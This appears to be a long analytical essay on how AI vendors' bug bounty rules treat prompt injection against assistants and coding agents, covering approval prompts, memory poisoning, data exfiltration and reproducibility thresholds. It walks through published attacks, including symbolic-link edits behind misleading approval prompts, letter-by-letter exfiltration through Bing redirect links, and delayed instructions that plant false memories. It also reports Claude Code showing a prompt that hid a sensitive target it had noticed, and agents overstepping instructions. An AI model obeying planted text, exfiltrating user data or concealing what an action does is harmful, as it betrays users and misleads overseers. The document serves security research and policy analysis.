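No such question appears when Claude Code runs on GitHub, because no one is there to answer it. Adversa AI found that a malicious pull request could start its own servers there and steal the machine's secrets. A public advisory, OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q*, describes essentially the same attack as a vulnerability in Claude Code Action, but Anthropic rejected the desktop version. The difference suggests that an attack recognised as a vulnerability can count as intended behaviour if the user has answered a vague question with one click.

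The user's permission can also go out of date. According to Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, coding agents ask only once whether to trust a folder, although the files that control the agent may change later. A developer who trusted a harmless project in March could download a malicious update in June without being asked again. In a copy of its documentation from 24 November 2026, Anthropic describes a separate approval prompt for a project's MCP servers but notes that some sessions skip it.

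A vendor can make the same mistake when it grants a broad permission itself. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could contact only approved internet addresses, including Anthropic's own. An outside researcher planted a file with hidden instructions and an attacker's access key, and the agent uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account, much as in Rehberger's attack on Claude. The filter allowed the upload because it went to an approved address.

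Anthropic treated this as its own failure and changed the filter to reject other people's keys. It concluded that approving an address means approving everything a program can do there. The same reasoning applies when a user approves a folder or a mail service, but the user bears more of the risk in those cases under the bounty rules.

### Permission after a misleading question

Vendors disagree mostly about cases where the user approved one action and the assistant took another. *GhostApproval*, by the security company Wiz, tested six coding assistants for this in early 2026. Wiz built a project containing what looked like an ordinary settings file but was a symbolic link to a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer, such as the list of keys that allow remote login. The project's instructions were to add a line to the settings file. An assistant that followed the link could give the attacker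 lasting access to the machine.

| Assistant | When the user could object | Vendor's response by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Augment | Never | Acknowledged the report |
| Amazon Q Developer | After the change | Fixed it and assigned a CVE |
| Windsurf | After the change | Acknowledged the report |
| Cursor | Before the change, but the question named only the link | Fixed it and issued a CVE |
| Google Antigravity | Before the change, but the question named only the link | Fixed it and was considering a CVE |
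| Claude Code | Before the change, but the question named only the link | Rejected the report |

Wiz emphasises that most of the larger vendors treated the behaviour as a vulnerability. But Amazon's assistant changed the file before asking, which is a simpler failure than asking a misleading question. Only three products asked first and concealed the real target. Two of their three vendors fixed the problem, which still favours Wiz, but only by a narrow majority.

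Claude Code's case was especially awkward because the product left out information that it had and the user needed. It had identified the file in its written reasoning as a link to something sensitive, but on screen it asked only whether to edit the harmless-looking file.

Anthropic replied that the scenario was outside its threat model because the user had first trusted the folder and then approved the edit. Wiz objected that people can't meaningfully approve a change when the approval prompt shows the wrong target. The objection seems right, because trusting the folder might make the user responsible for a bad edit inside it, but the remote-login keys were outside it.

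Claude Code now warns users about such links. Anthropic told Wiz that the warning had shipped in version 2.1.32, nine days before Wiz submitted its report. But Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected, and neither company explains the discrepancy.

The security company Checkmarx received a similar answer to an earlier report. Anthropic closed the report because the user could see the command and reject it, and invited Checkmarx to return with an attack that ran code without a confirmation prompt. This is a clear standard if the prompt is accurate.

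Attackers can sometimes also forge the approval prompt. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Lies-in-the-Loop” Attack Undermines AI Safety Dialogs* covered demonstrations in which attackers tampered with the text of Claude Code's approval dialogs. In Microsoft's Copilot Chat, poor handling of formatting let injected elements mislead the user. Under a rule that considers only whether the user clicked to approve, neither case would count as a product flaw, even though the attacker had written part of what the user approved.

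The Browser Company's rules could lead to the same result. They exclude attacks that need a click on "allow" in "relevant permission prompts" and attacks that trick people into bypassing "clear intention dialogs". The words "relevant" and "clear" are open to interpretation. If a dialog offers to save delivery details but changes the recovery address, it is hardly clear, and a researcher could argue that neither exclusion applies. The company has sole discretion to decide whether they do.

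Google's reward terms for Chrome are more helpful on this point. As The Hacker News reported them, they cover leaks that the user had no "effective opportunity" to approve, and a misleading dialog arguably denies the user that opportunity. The matching rule for rogue actions mentions only a lack of confirmation, so a researcher whose attack tricked the user into confirming would have a weaker case.

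### A malicious prompt that an employee ran

Anthropic's engineering post describes an attack in which the user personally gave the harmful instruction. In February 2026, during an internal security exercise, a researcher emailed an Anthropic employee to ask for help with what looked like routine work. The email contained a prompt to paste into Claude Code, and the employee ran it. Along with ordinary setup steps, the prompt included an instruction to read the credentials for an Amazon cloud account and send them to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 retries.

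This was a direct prompt injection, although the victim typed it. The result measures how reliably one prompt worked once somebody had been persuaded to run it. It doesn't measure how often Claude obeys a web page, because no web page was involved, and it doesn't show that 24 out of 25 employees would fall for the email.

The exercise nevertheless shows a weakness in relying on the user's wishes, because a safeguard that compares each action with the request has little to detect when that request contains the instructions for the theft. Anthropic said that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. In its view, the only defence that would work was to limit the agent's environment, for example by keeping the credentials out of reach or blocking the outgoing message.

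Outside researchers would struggle to claim a bounty for this attack. Anthropic excludes social engineering, including phishing, and The Browser Company excludes malicious prompts that users type themselves. Chromium treats whatever people enter into Chrome's AI features as trusted. This includes pasted text, because many people routinely copy and paste when using them.

A vendor's bounty rules are a poor guide to which risks it takes seriously, because it may work to reduce a danger that it doesn't pay researchers to report. Chrome's developers, for example, make some effort to stop people from pasting scripts into the address bar, but they don't consider it a vulnerability when a user knowingly runs one. Anthropic similarly considers the phishing exercise one of the two incidents from which it learned the most about containing agents.

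### How much a click can prove

The argument for holding users responsible is that software has to follow someone's instructions. If a vendor had to prevent every harmful action a user might be persuaded to approve, its agent could do little useful work. A bug bounty would have the same problem, since a persuasive enough email can get someone to approve almost anything. Anthropic also points out that the typical Claude Code user is a developer, who can read commands and already installs software from strangers several times a week.

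The main objection to relying on the user's permission is that people approve prompts out of habit. Anthropic found that users approved about 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts and paid less attention as the prompts accumulated. The percentage alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands were presumably harmless. A better measure would be how often people approve a harmful command hidden among ordinary ones, which Anthropic doesn't report.

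Anthropic's product changes suggest that it considered the problem serious. It put Claude Code's commands in a sandbox that blocks network access by default, which reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent. Claude Cowork's users often can't read commands, so Anthropic decided that approval was the wrong safeguard and confined the agent's code to a virtual machine, a simulated computer with access only to the folders the user selects.

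A second objection applies even to careful users. A permission prompt shows the action an agent proposes to take, but usually not the text that led to it. Suppose the shopper has asked for help returning the heater, and the assistant requests permission to email the order history to an address on the shop's page. The shopper may assume that returns require this. If the prompt showed that the instruction came from a customer review, the shopper would probably refuse.

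Parker describes how Chrome's agent asks for confirmation when a user is more likely to notice a problem. It must get confirmation before opening certain banking or medical sites and before signing in with a saved password. It also tries to pause before making purchases or sending messages. These requests are less frequent than a prompt for every command, and most people understand what a payment is. But the shopper still can't see whether hidden text influenced the choice of heater.

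A fairer bounty rule would let a user's approval excuse only what the approval prompt accurately described. The attack that Checkmarx first reported would probably remain excluded, because the user could see the command. The hidden link in Wiz's test would qualify, because the prompt named the wrong file. Trusting a folder would cover only the dangers mentioned in the trust question, which would give vendors a reason to mention more of them. Triagers could apply this rule by comparing a screenshot of the prompt with what the agent did, without guessing how attentive a reasonable user would be.

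The rule would be less useful for products that no longer require the user's approval. According to OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, many developers already run coding agents with automatic approval turned on. By November 2026, auto mode was the default in Claude Code's terminal and Visual Studio Code versions. In this mode, a second model reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. In May, Anthropic reported that the second model missed about 17 per cent of the actions in which Claude overstepped its instructions.

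When the reviewer lets a harmful action through, the user hasn't approved that action and may never have chosen the mode, so Anthropic's argument that the user confirmed a prompt doesn't apply. The company's May 2026 bounty policy covers bypassed prompts and automatically accepted edits, but has no rule for a harmful action that Anthropic's own model approved.

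## When an injection reaches other sessions or other users

"Cross-session" can refer to three problems. An injection can make a service show one user's data to another user, or send a user's stored memories or past chats to an attacker. It can also plant an instruction that takes effect in a later conversation.

| Problem | In the heater example | Boundary crossed |
|---|---|---|
| One user sees another's data | A stranger gets the assistant to repeat what the shopper typed | Between two users' accounts |
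| An attacker receives stored memories or chats | The shop's page makes the assistant send the shop what it remembers about the shopper | Between the user's private history and the outside world |
| A planted instruction acts later | The page makes the assistant remember the shop as the best source on heaters, and the assistant recommends it a month later | Between a page's text and the user's saved preferences |

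The argument for excluding same-page influence doesn't apply to these cases, because it depends on the shop already controlling what its own page says. The shop doesn't control another customer's conversation, the shopper's saved memories or the assistant's answers after the shopper has closed the page. Some vendors' broader exclusions for manipulated output may still cover the planted recommendation.

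### One user's words in another user's answer

Microsoft calls this problem input extraction and rates it Important or Low, depending on how confidential the exposed text is. Microsoft never rates it Critical, the rating for an injection that steals data without a click, even though the victim does nothing except use the service.

The rating also affects payment. The 20 October 2026 version of Microsoft's Copilot bounty pays up to $4,000 for an Important flaw of this type and nothing for a Low one. If the same text leaked through a badly configured storage account, Microsoft would treat the flaw as ordinary information disclosure, which pays up to $6,000 when rated Important.

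Judging severity by the exposed text makes sense for a real leak but is awkward for a test, because researchers who use two test accounts write the "victim's" text themselves. The same flaw could expose a question about heaters or a medical history. Microsoft's table doesn't explain how to classify invented data.

A language model can't look up other people's conversations, so their words have to reach it through training or through something users share, such as a cache. A researcher also has to rule out that the model made up a plausible conversation, and Microsoft counts such a leak as a flaw only if an attacker can be sufficiently confident in the result. The researcher could show this by typing a random phrase into one account and extracting it from another.

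Some leaks between users get a higher rating. PointGuard AI's *Three Copilot CVEs Land in One Patch Tuesday* describes three Critical flaws that Microsoft disclosed on 7 May 2026. At least one let an attacker's input expose data that should have stayed with the original user or tenant (an organisation's separate area of a shared cloud service). Microsoft listed all three as information disclosure, so it probably didn't rate them as input extraction.

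### How an assistant remembers

The other two problems depend on how an assistant stores what it learns. Tenable's *HackedGPT*, which the security company published in November 2025, describes the process in ChatGPT:

1. The user asks ChatGPT to remember something, or the model decides that a detail is worth keeping.
2. The model calls a memory tool, which saves the detail.
3. In later conversations, the service adds the saved memories to the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions.
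4. The model takes the memories into account before each answer.

A memory can be a fact about the user or an instruction about how to answer. If an injection on a web page creates a memory, the attacker's words move from the input the model should trust least to the input it should trust most. A filter that scans web pages won't catch them in later conversations, because the page is no longer part of the input.

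### Memories and chats sent to an attacker

OpenAI had tried to keep web pages away from users' memories. A separate model, which Tenable calls SearchGPT, did the browsing and had no access to the memories or the rest of the conversation. Tenable got around this separation as follows:

1. The attacker left instructions in the comments under a blog post.
2. The user asked ChatGPT to summarise the post. SearchGPT read the comment and ended its summary with instructions for ChatGPT, which a display flaw hid from the user.
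3. The user sent another message. ChatGPT reread the conversation, found the instructions in what looked like its own earlier answer and followed them.
4. ChatGPT's next answer contained images whose addresses spelled out private information, one letter at a time.

OpenAI checked addresses before displaying images, but Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) reports that the check always approved links to bing.com. Bing's search results use these links to redirect people to other sites. Tenable therefore got Bing to index a page for each letter of the alphabet and used the resulting links to send out the data.

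The summary in step 2 could look normal to the user, so anyone who judged the attack by that answer alone would miss the leak that followed.

Tenable first tried to report the memory attack on 23 December 2024. According to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, OpenAI repeatedly directed Tenable to its bounty platform, which Tenable said it couldn't use. Tenable sent the full report directly to OpenAI on 30 December. It then asked for an update six times between January and mid-March 2025, but its timeline lists no replies. Tenable rated the flaw Medium and published the advisory before OpenAI had fixed it. By November, OpenAI had fixed some of the flaws Tenable had found, but several of the attacks still worked with GPT-5.

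Google responded faster to a similar attack on Gemini. It had already restricted the images and links that could carry data out of Gemini's answers, so Tenable used Gemini's browsing tool instead. The injected text made Gemini open a page on an attacker's server, with the user's saved information and location in the page's address. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* gives the timeline:

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
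|---|---|
| 16 April | Tenable reports the flaw |
| 17 April | Google classifies it as an abuse risk |
| 5 June | Google assigns it a severity of S2 |
| 12 June | Google awards a bounty |
| 18 June | Google tells Tenable that it has fixed the flaw |

Both attacks send private data to an attacker, so a programme that judges reports by outcome should accept them. They may also expose more of the victim's data than an attack on a single open page would, because memories can contain details from conversations that ended months earlier.

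### Instructions that take effect later

Tenable also made the ChatGPT leak persistent by injecting text that caused ChatGPT to save a memory with instructions to leak private information in every answer. ChatGPT then sent data to the attacker in later conversations, even if the user never opened the blog again. Blocking the images would stop this leak but leave the memory in place.

Google had trained Gemini not to save memories just because a document contained an instruction to do so. Johann Rehberger got around this by making the instruction conditional on something the user was likely to say or do, so that Gemini saved the memory in response to the user. The saved memory described the user as a 102-year-old flat-earther living in the Matrix.

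Google judged this attack unlikely and low in impact. In a statement in Slashdot's *New Hack Uses Prompt Injection To Corrupt Gemini's Long-Term Memory*, it argued that an attacker first had to trick someone into summarising a malicious document, and that Gemini's memory had limited effects. Rehberger's account, Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, argues that a false memory could still affect an individual significantly, because it might influence later decisions.

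Rehberger had reported the delaying technique more than a year earlier. According to Techzine, Google restricted the links that had carried data out of Gemini but did nothing further about delayed instructions, because it knew of no remaining way to leak the data. Rehberger could therefore reuse the technique to change memories.

An attacker can also plant instructions in stored data other than memories. In Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025), a malicious website ran Google searches in a user's browser, which put instructions into the user's search history. Gemini later read that history to personalise its answers. When the user typed an ordinary greeting, Gemini displayed a link containing the user's saved information. Clicking the link would send that information to the attacker. Google withdrew the vulnerable model.

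Businesses already try to plant memories in AI assistants for advertising. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) reports that over 60 days, its researchers found 50 prompts written to do this, from 31 companies, in emailed links. Many companies put the links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking a button opened the reader's assistant with a prompt that asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. All 31 companies were real businesses, and one sold security products.

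Microsoft warns that text hidden in documents, emails and web pages can also plant memories, although the companies it observed used links. It doesn't report how many of the 50 prompts worked. Success varied between assistants and over time, and some previously reported attacks no longer worked on Copilot. The findings are strong evidence that companies are trying to influence assistants' memories, but they provide little evidence of how often they succeed.

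OpenAI had already tried to block this route in ChatGPT. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* describes how ChatGPT automatically submitted a prompt contained in a link, and how that prompt could tell ChatGPT to save a memory. Tenable reported this in April 2025. OpenAI's first fix didn't fully work, and in July OpenAI told Tenable that it had added protections against automatic submission.

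Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of the document route. A shared document contains a hidden instruction, but nothing happens when Copilot reads it. Days later, an unrelated message triggers the instruction, Copilot saves a memory, and the attacker starts receiving every update to the user's schedule. Microsoft based the example on reports from Rehberger and two other researchers. Microsoft doesn't explain how the instruction reaches the later conversation when Copilot hasn't yet saved anything to memory.

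Before saving a memory, Microsoft 365 Copilot scans content for injections and checks whether saving the memory matches what the user wanted. The second check should help when a user asks only for a summary but the document contains an instruction to save a memory. It may be less useful against "Summarize with AI" buttons, because the prompt the user submits includes an instruction to remember something.

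Microsoft's security researchers compare planted recommendations to adware and warn that they could bias advice about health or money. But Microsoft's severity table assigns no rating to a planted recommendation if the only result is a biased answer.

### Why Google pays less for context manipulation

Google can reward a planted memory under its context manipulation category even if no data leaks. The top base reward is $5,000, a third of the amount for exfiltration. Google doesn't explain the difference in its announcement.

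TechRadar reports that the eight categories are labeled S1, S2 and A1 to A6. The letters probably stand for "security" and "abuse". If the labels follow the order of the reward table, exfiltration is a security category and context manipulation is an abuse category. A March 2025 copy of Google's earlier abuse rules describes abuse risks as "often inherent to product features", whereas a security vulnerability has a loophole that needs fixing. Memory fits the abuse description because an assistant that learns from conversations has to let some of what it reads change its memory.

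The cap may also be lower because there is no further harm. According to SecurityWeek, one panel reviews all reports and awards the highest amount available in either the abuse or the security table. A planted memory that leaked data could therefore earn up to $15,000 as exfiltration. A researcher who showed only that the assistant now favours the heater shop could earn at most $5,000.

That difference is reasonable, since a user can delete a false memory but can't take back leaked data. This reason is weaker if the user never discovers the memory, and Microsoft warns that people may not realise someone has tampered with their assistant or know how to check.

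Google requires the manipulation to be persistent, which excludes injections that change answers only in the current conversation, such as Trail of Bits' injection of a false claim about the first man on the Moon. Nassi, Cohen and Yair similarly separate short-term context poisoning from permanent memory poisoning in their study of 14 attack scenarios against Gemini-powered assistants.

Their attacks arrived through emails, calendar invitations and shared documents, which can also persist. A malicious invitation might stay in the shopper's calendar for months and affect Gemini each time it reads the calendar. Google refers to a victim's "AI environment", but it is unclear whether that includes a calendar or only data the assistant stores.

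Briefly's *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs*, a digest of a news report, adds that the manipulation must happen "without significant user interaction". This presumably excludes a prompt that an attacker persuades someone to paste into Gemini. It is less clear whether Rehberger's attack would qualify, because the victim had to request a summary and then do something else. Google had cited those steps as evidence that the attack was unlikely, but both are normal uses of an assistant. If requesting a summary counted as significant interaction, few injections in documents could qualify.

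### A document store that everyone uses

Many companies' assistants answer questions from a shared collection of documents. The service searches the collection for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Suppose the recalled heater's manufacturer has a support assistant that works this way, and an attacker adds a document saying the heater is safe. The assistant might then repeat this to every customer who asks about the heater, without leaking any data or taking any action.

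HackerOne's *AI Security Bounty Engagement Best Practices* advises companies that run bounties on its platform. In one example, an attacker plants or replaces documents that an AI assistant searches, and the resulting answers mislead everyone who uses the assistant. The guide rates this attack Critical, with an example reward of $7,000. It rates an injection that changes another user's settings lower, at High, with a reward of $5,000.

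The guide also tells companies not to reward harmless hallucinations or irrelevant outputs. Its severity levels are only examples, and each company sets its own rules.

HackerOne's example combines two different situations. An attacker who overwrites the manufacturer's documents without permission has bypassed its access controls, which would be a security flaw even if no language model used the documents. The harder case is a document store that anyone can add to, such as one that includes customer reviews. A review that falsely calls the heater safe is ordinary misinformation. But if text in the review makes the assistant ignore the manufacturer's recall notice, the reviewer controls how the assistant presents the manufacturer's document.

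Microsoft's first AI bounty, in October 2023, was closer to HackerOne's position. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft launches AI bounty program to find vulnerabilities* reports that it covered changes to Bing's chat behaviour "across user boundaries", meaning changes that affected all other users. It also covered ways to break the protections on memory between conversations. Microsoft removed its list of in-scope vulnerabilities in November 2024 and referred researchers to its severity classification. The current classification doesn't rate manipulated output, however many people see it. A researcher who poisoned the heater store would probably have to show unauthorised access or a data leak to earn a bounty from Microsoft.

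### Whether persistence and reach decide the matter

The main programmes' rules only partly support the idea, which these cases might suggest, that how long an attack lasts and how many people it affects matter more than whether it leaks data or only changes answers.

| Finding | Lasts beyond the conversation? | Affects other people's sessions? | Leaks data or takes an action? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
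| False summary of the heater page | No | Yes, if they ask about the page | No | Usually excluded |
| Theft of the shopper's mail | No | Not necessarily | Yes | Usually accepted |
| Memory that favours the shop | Yes | No | No | Google may pay; Microsoft gives biased answers no rating |
| Poisoned document store | Yes | Yes | No | Critical in HackerOne's guide; Microsoft gives false answers no rating |

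The mail theft qualifies even though it doesn't persist or affect many people. A popular heater page could mislead thousands of people who ask for a summary, but the main programmes don't make an exception for popular pages.

Tenable's work on web search also shows why reach alone is a poor test. Its researchers built sites on obscure subjects and showed the injected text only to OpenAI's browsing system. When a user asked ChatGPT about one of those subjects, the injection changed the answer without the user choosing to open the site. An attack like this could reach anyone who asks about the site's subject. But a site's owner can already influence search answers by publishing false information. Few other sources covered Tenable's subjects, so the experiment is weak evidence of what would happen with more popular ones.

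Persistence and reach matter most when an attack only changes what people see. Google's phishing category requires injected HTML to persist and reach other users, but Google doesn't set those conditions for data theft. Crossing a trust boundary still matters in deciding whether there is a flaw at all. Summaries of a shop's own page don't cross one, even if there are a thousand of them. A planted memory does, because it turns a page's text into a user's preference. An injection in a shared store can too, because it can let one contributor control how the assistant uses other people's documents.

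The number of people affected is also an incomplete measure because other software may rely on the answer. SafeBreach (2026) argues that attacks on an assistant's output alone can have a much broader impact, and that vendors should consider what relies on that output outside the AI system. If a retailer's ordering software automatically acted on answers from the manufacturer's support assistant, one false answer could put recalled heaters back on sale. Google recognised a similar risk in its 2023 entry on decision-making tools, which its staff explained in Dark Reading's *Establishing reward criteria for reporting bugs in AI products*.

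It is also difficult to show safely how many people an injection can affect. Poisoning a live document store would mislead real customers, so HackerOne recommends giving researchers a test copy with dummy data that the company can reset. Without one, a researcher may be able to use two accounts to show that one person's document changes another's answer. The company would then have to work out from the system's design how many others the attack could affect.

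## Whether a bounty suits a flaw that works only some of the time

A bug bounty is easiest to run when each report describes one flaw that engineers can reproduce and fix. If a researcher reports a missing permission check, a developer adds it, and anyone who reports the same gap later earns nothing. Prompt injection fits this arrangement badly because an attack may work on one attempt and fail on the next, and a model trained to ignore one planted sentence may still follow a reworded version. This gives vendors a practical reason to keep their rules narrow, whatever they think about trust boundaries.

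### One weakness, many variants

Google described the problem after its first year of paying for flaws in generative AI. Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, gave three reasons for excluding jailbreaks:

- A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to assess.
- Google pays only the first person to report a flaw, and it is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same flaw.
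- A model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so stopping all of them may be infeasible.

The point about the user's own session doesn't apply to indirect injection, which has a victim, but the other two do. Suppose one researcher hides text that makes Gemini leave out the heater's safety complaints, and another gets the same result with different wording. If Google treats these as two flaws, it could keep paying for rewordings of one trick. If it treats them as one, the second researcher earns nothing, even if the new wording gets past a filter that stopped the first.

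Other common bounty rules cause the same difficulty. Google's earlier abuse rules excluded issues the company already knew about, and Anthropic pays one bounty for all vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. Read literally, either rule could end payments for prompt injection, because every injection exploits a weakness that all the vendors know about. To keep paying, a vendor has to define the flaw more narrowly, for example as a network filter that lets data reach an attacker's account. Engineers can repair that filter, and triagers can tell whether two reports describe it.

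OpenAI made the argument about repairs in a July 2024 copy of its bounty rules, saying that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. It excluded the content of prompts and responses unless a report also showed a directly verifiable security impact on one of its services. In very limited cases, it was willing to reward academic research on model safety, which better suits a problem with no single repair.

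Google took a similar position when it opened its AI reward programme in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek, Google did not consider such a programme "the right format for addressing content-related issues", because its main purpose was to encourage people to report security and abuse problems and to reward them promptly. Google directs content problems to the feedback buttons in its products, which record details such as the model version and the user's context.

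Those details matter because outside reports often lack them. Brown and Jaycox wrote that Google sometimes couldn't reproduce a problem even from a clear report with a video. Closely related models can respond differently, and a problem can disappear and return as Google adjusts a model.

But feedback buttons are a poor way to find planted text, because a shopper who reads a plausible summary of the heater page has no reason to press one. A researcher who planted the text knows the summary is false but has little financial reason to report it.

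### Repairing the system around the model

David C of the National Cyber Security Centre thought it quite possible that prompt injection will never be completely cured, but developers can still make attacks less likely and less damaging. He warned against relying on filters that block known phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways. He put more weight on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that limits what the system can do whatever the model produces. A simple one is to reduce an assistant's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no access to sensitive tools. He suggested that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

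His advice shows that the argument about repairs is stronger for some flaws than for others. Ordinary code can stop an assistant from sending mail to an unknown address, but it can't judge whether a summary of the heater page is fair. Engineers who receive a report of a false summary may therefore have little to repair except the model.

The main obstacle to a bounty is the lack of a lasting repair, not the number of variants. SQL injection also affected a huge number of websites, but each vulnerable field was a separate flaw that developers could fix in the same known way, so each bounty could lead to a lasting repair. With a manipulated answer, the vendor might pay for one wording and remain just as exposed to the next.

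### OpenAI's two programmes

OpenAI partly moved away from its 2024 position when it opened the Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026. The new programme accepts reports of hijacked agents even when they describe no conventional vulnerability. OpenAI still sends reports of access beyond a user's permissions to its older Security Bug Bounty, and its staff can move reports between the two programmes.

The choice of programme may affect the payment. At launch, OpenAI's safety programme offered up to $7,500 for a severe, consistently reproducible problem submitted with clear recommended steps or mitigations, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. The security programme's maximum was then $100,000, DIGIT reported. In November 2026, OpenAI raised its top bounty to $172,000, including bonuses, for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI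 raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

Someone whose injection empties a mailbox therefore has a reason to argue that it is a security vulnerability. The gap in rewards may be smaller for a typical report, because few flaws earn the maximum. The July 2024 copy of OpenAI's security rules listed a usual range of $200 to $6,500.

OpenAI still excludes jailbreaks from its public bounty programme for safety issues, but it periodically invites researchers to apply for private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks in ChatGPT Agent. Google also planned grants for selected researchers to study jailbreaks, partly to learn how to classify their impact and recognise duplicates. Both arrangements let a company pay for work on a broad weakness without promising a reward for every variant.

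### What the 50 per cent rule excludes

OpenAI accepts a report of a hijacked agent only if the attack works at least half the time. It doesn't explain the threshold, but one advantage is that reports are quick to check. If an attack works half the time, a triager who makes five independent attempts has a 97 per cent chance of at least one success.

Less reliable attacks take much more work to verify. Brown and Jaycox wrote that when an attack fails for Google's staff, they may be doing something wrong, the report may be mistaken, or the attack may work only about once in a hundred attempts. At that rate, a triager would need about 300 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success.

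An attack that takes a lot of work to check can still be dangerous. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an attack that works 8 per cent of the time, the chance over ten attempts is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57 per cent.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in ten attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of success | Meets OpenAI's threshold? |
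|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 299 | No |
| 8% | 57% | 36 | No |
| 10% | 65% | 29 | No |
| 50% | 99.9% | 5 | Yes |

The 10 per cent row matches the rate Opera measured for the attack on its Neon browser. Opera still fixed that flaw, but an equally unreliable attack on an OpenAI agent would fail the 50 per cent rule.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which may be wrong when an attacker repeatedly targets one person. An attack might work every time on the 8 per cent of people who use certain settings, and never on anyone else. Ten attempts against one randomly chosen user would then have an 8 per cent chance of success, the same as a single attempt. When an attacker targets many people, independence doesn't change the average number affected. If 1,000 shoppers ask for a summary of the heater page, an attack with an 8 per cent success rate will affect 80 of them on average.

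tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* uses the same rate to argue that strict reproduction rules exclude most real findings. In its example, an agent makes a million tool calls a day, and an injection that works 8 per cent of the time causes 80,000 unauthorised transfers. That total is too high for most realistic attacks, because every call would have to encounter the injection and be able to send money. If only one call in 10,000 did, there would be about eight unauthorised transfers a day, which any payment company would still want to know about.

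### Measuring the rate

The threshold also requires someone to measure the success rate, and a short test gives only a rough estimate. If an attack succeeds in ten of twenty trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate, calculated with the exact binomial method, runs from about 27 to 73 per cent.

Some reports would therefore pass or fail by luck. An attack with a true rate of 40 per cent has about a 24 per cent chance of succeeding at least ten times in twenty trials, and one with a true rate of 60 per cent has about a 13 per cent chance of succeeding fewer than ten times. Fifty successes in a hundred trials would narrow the interval to roughly 40 to 60 per cent. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how many trials a researcher should run.

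tianpan.co proposes a more useful standard. A researcher would record the model version, its configuration and the success rate over at least twenty attempts, and include a log of at least one full success. The vendor would then pay more for more reliable attacks. In one of its examples, an attack succeeds in 12 of 50 attempts. The 95 per cent interval is about 13 to 38 per cent, so the attack almost certainly fails OpenAI's threshold, but there is no doubt that it works.

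A low success rate may also reflect the researcher's wording more than the weakness. Chen and colleagues made weak injections far more reliable by adapting the wording to each agent, and a patient criminal might do the same with an attack reported at 8 per cent. A fixed threshold gives honest researchers a reason to refine their attacks before reporting them, which delays the repair.

David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine an attack, so a company that logs failed tool calls may notice the early attempts. That is a good reason to give an unreliable attack a lower severity, but a weaker reason to reject one that empties a mailbox, since a single success may be enough. A vendor could accept leaks and unauthorised actions even at a low success rate, and pay less for less reliable attacks.

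Anthropic's May 2026 policy sets no minimum success rate. It requires enough detail to reproduce the problem and, when reports overlap, rewards the first one that Anthropic's staff can fully reproduce. An attack that works only some of the time could therefore qualify, but a researcher can't tell in advance how many times a triager will try the attack.

### When a security report becomes a safety report

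Vendors that separate security from model safety have to decide which category each injection falls under, and the decision affects who reads the report. Anthropic, whose bounty excludes model content and responses, promises to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days. It has a separate address for safety problems, but its policy mentions no deadline or reward for reports sent there.

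Johann Rehberger's October 2025 security report on file theft from Claude was first classified as a safety issue. Anthropic closed it after an hour, according to Embrace The Red, and reversed the decision after Rehberger published his findings, SecurityWeek reported.

Rehberger objected that safety protects people from accidents, while security protects them from adversaries. By that test, his report clearly described a security problem, because an attacker planted the instructions and received the files. The test is less decisive for false summaries. The heater shop is also an adversary if it plants text to deceive shoppers, but most vendors would still treat the result as a content problem.

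The answer is clearer when we consider repairs. Claude's tendency to obey planted text had no complete fix, but the leak could be fixed separately from the start. Rehberger suggested letting Claude's code environment communicate only with the logged-in user's own Anthropic account. This would close the route he had used, though it wouldn't stop Claude from obeying planted text. Anthropic later made a similar change to Claude Cowork.

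His attack also shows how hard it can be to reproduce a flaw. It worked on the first attempt, which he hadn't recorded, and then Claude refused his instructions for some time before he found another version that worked. A triager who had tested one of the failed versions might reasonably have concluded that there was no flaw.

A report that LayerX sent to Anthropic in 2026 is a harder case. LayerX edited the instruction file in a software project so that Claude Code treated an attack on a website as an authorised security test. Claude Code then extracted usernames and password hashes from a test site that LayerX had made vulnerable on purpose. On 29 March, Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and told LayerX to email its concerns about model safety. LayerX says it wrote to the addresses it was given that day and had received no reply or tracking number when it published.

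Anthropic's decision followed its policy, at least for the attack LayerX demonstrated. The person running Claude Code wanted the attack, and the instructions got the model to do something its rules forbid. That makes the attack a jailbreak, even though the instructions were in a file. The silence LayerX describes is harder to defend, because a company that redirects a report should make sure somebody receives it.

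LayerX also warned that a malicious public project could contain such a file and make Claude Code act against any developer who downloaded it. This would be an indirect injection with a clear victim. If a researcher puts both scenarios in one report, a triager may classify the whole report as a jailbreak. Anthropic asks for one vulnerability per report, and submitting them separately would make this mistake less likely.

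### Paying for a warning

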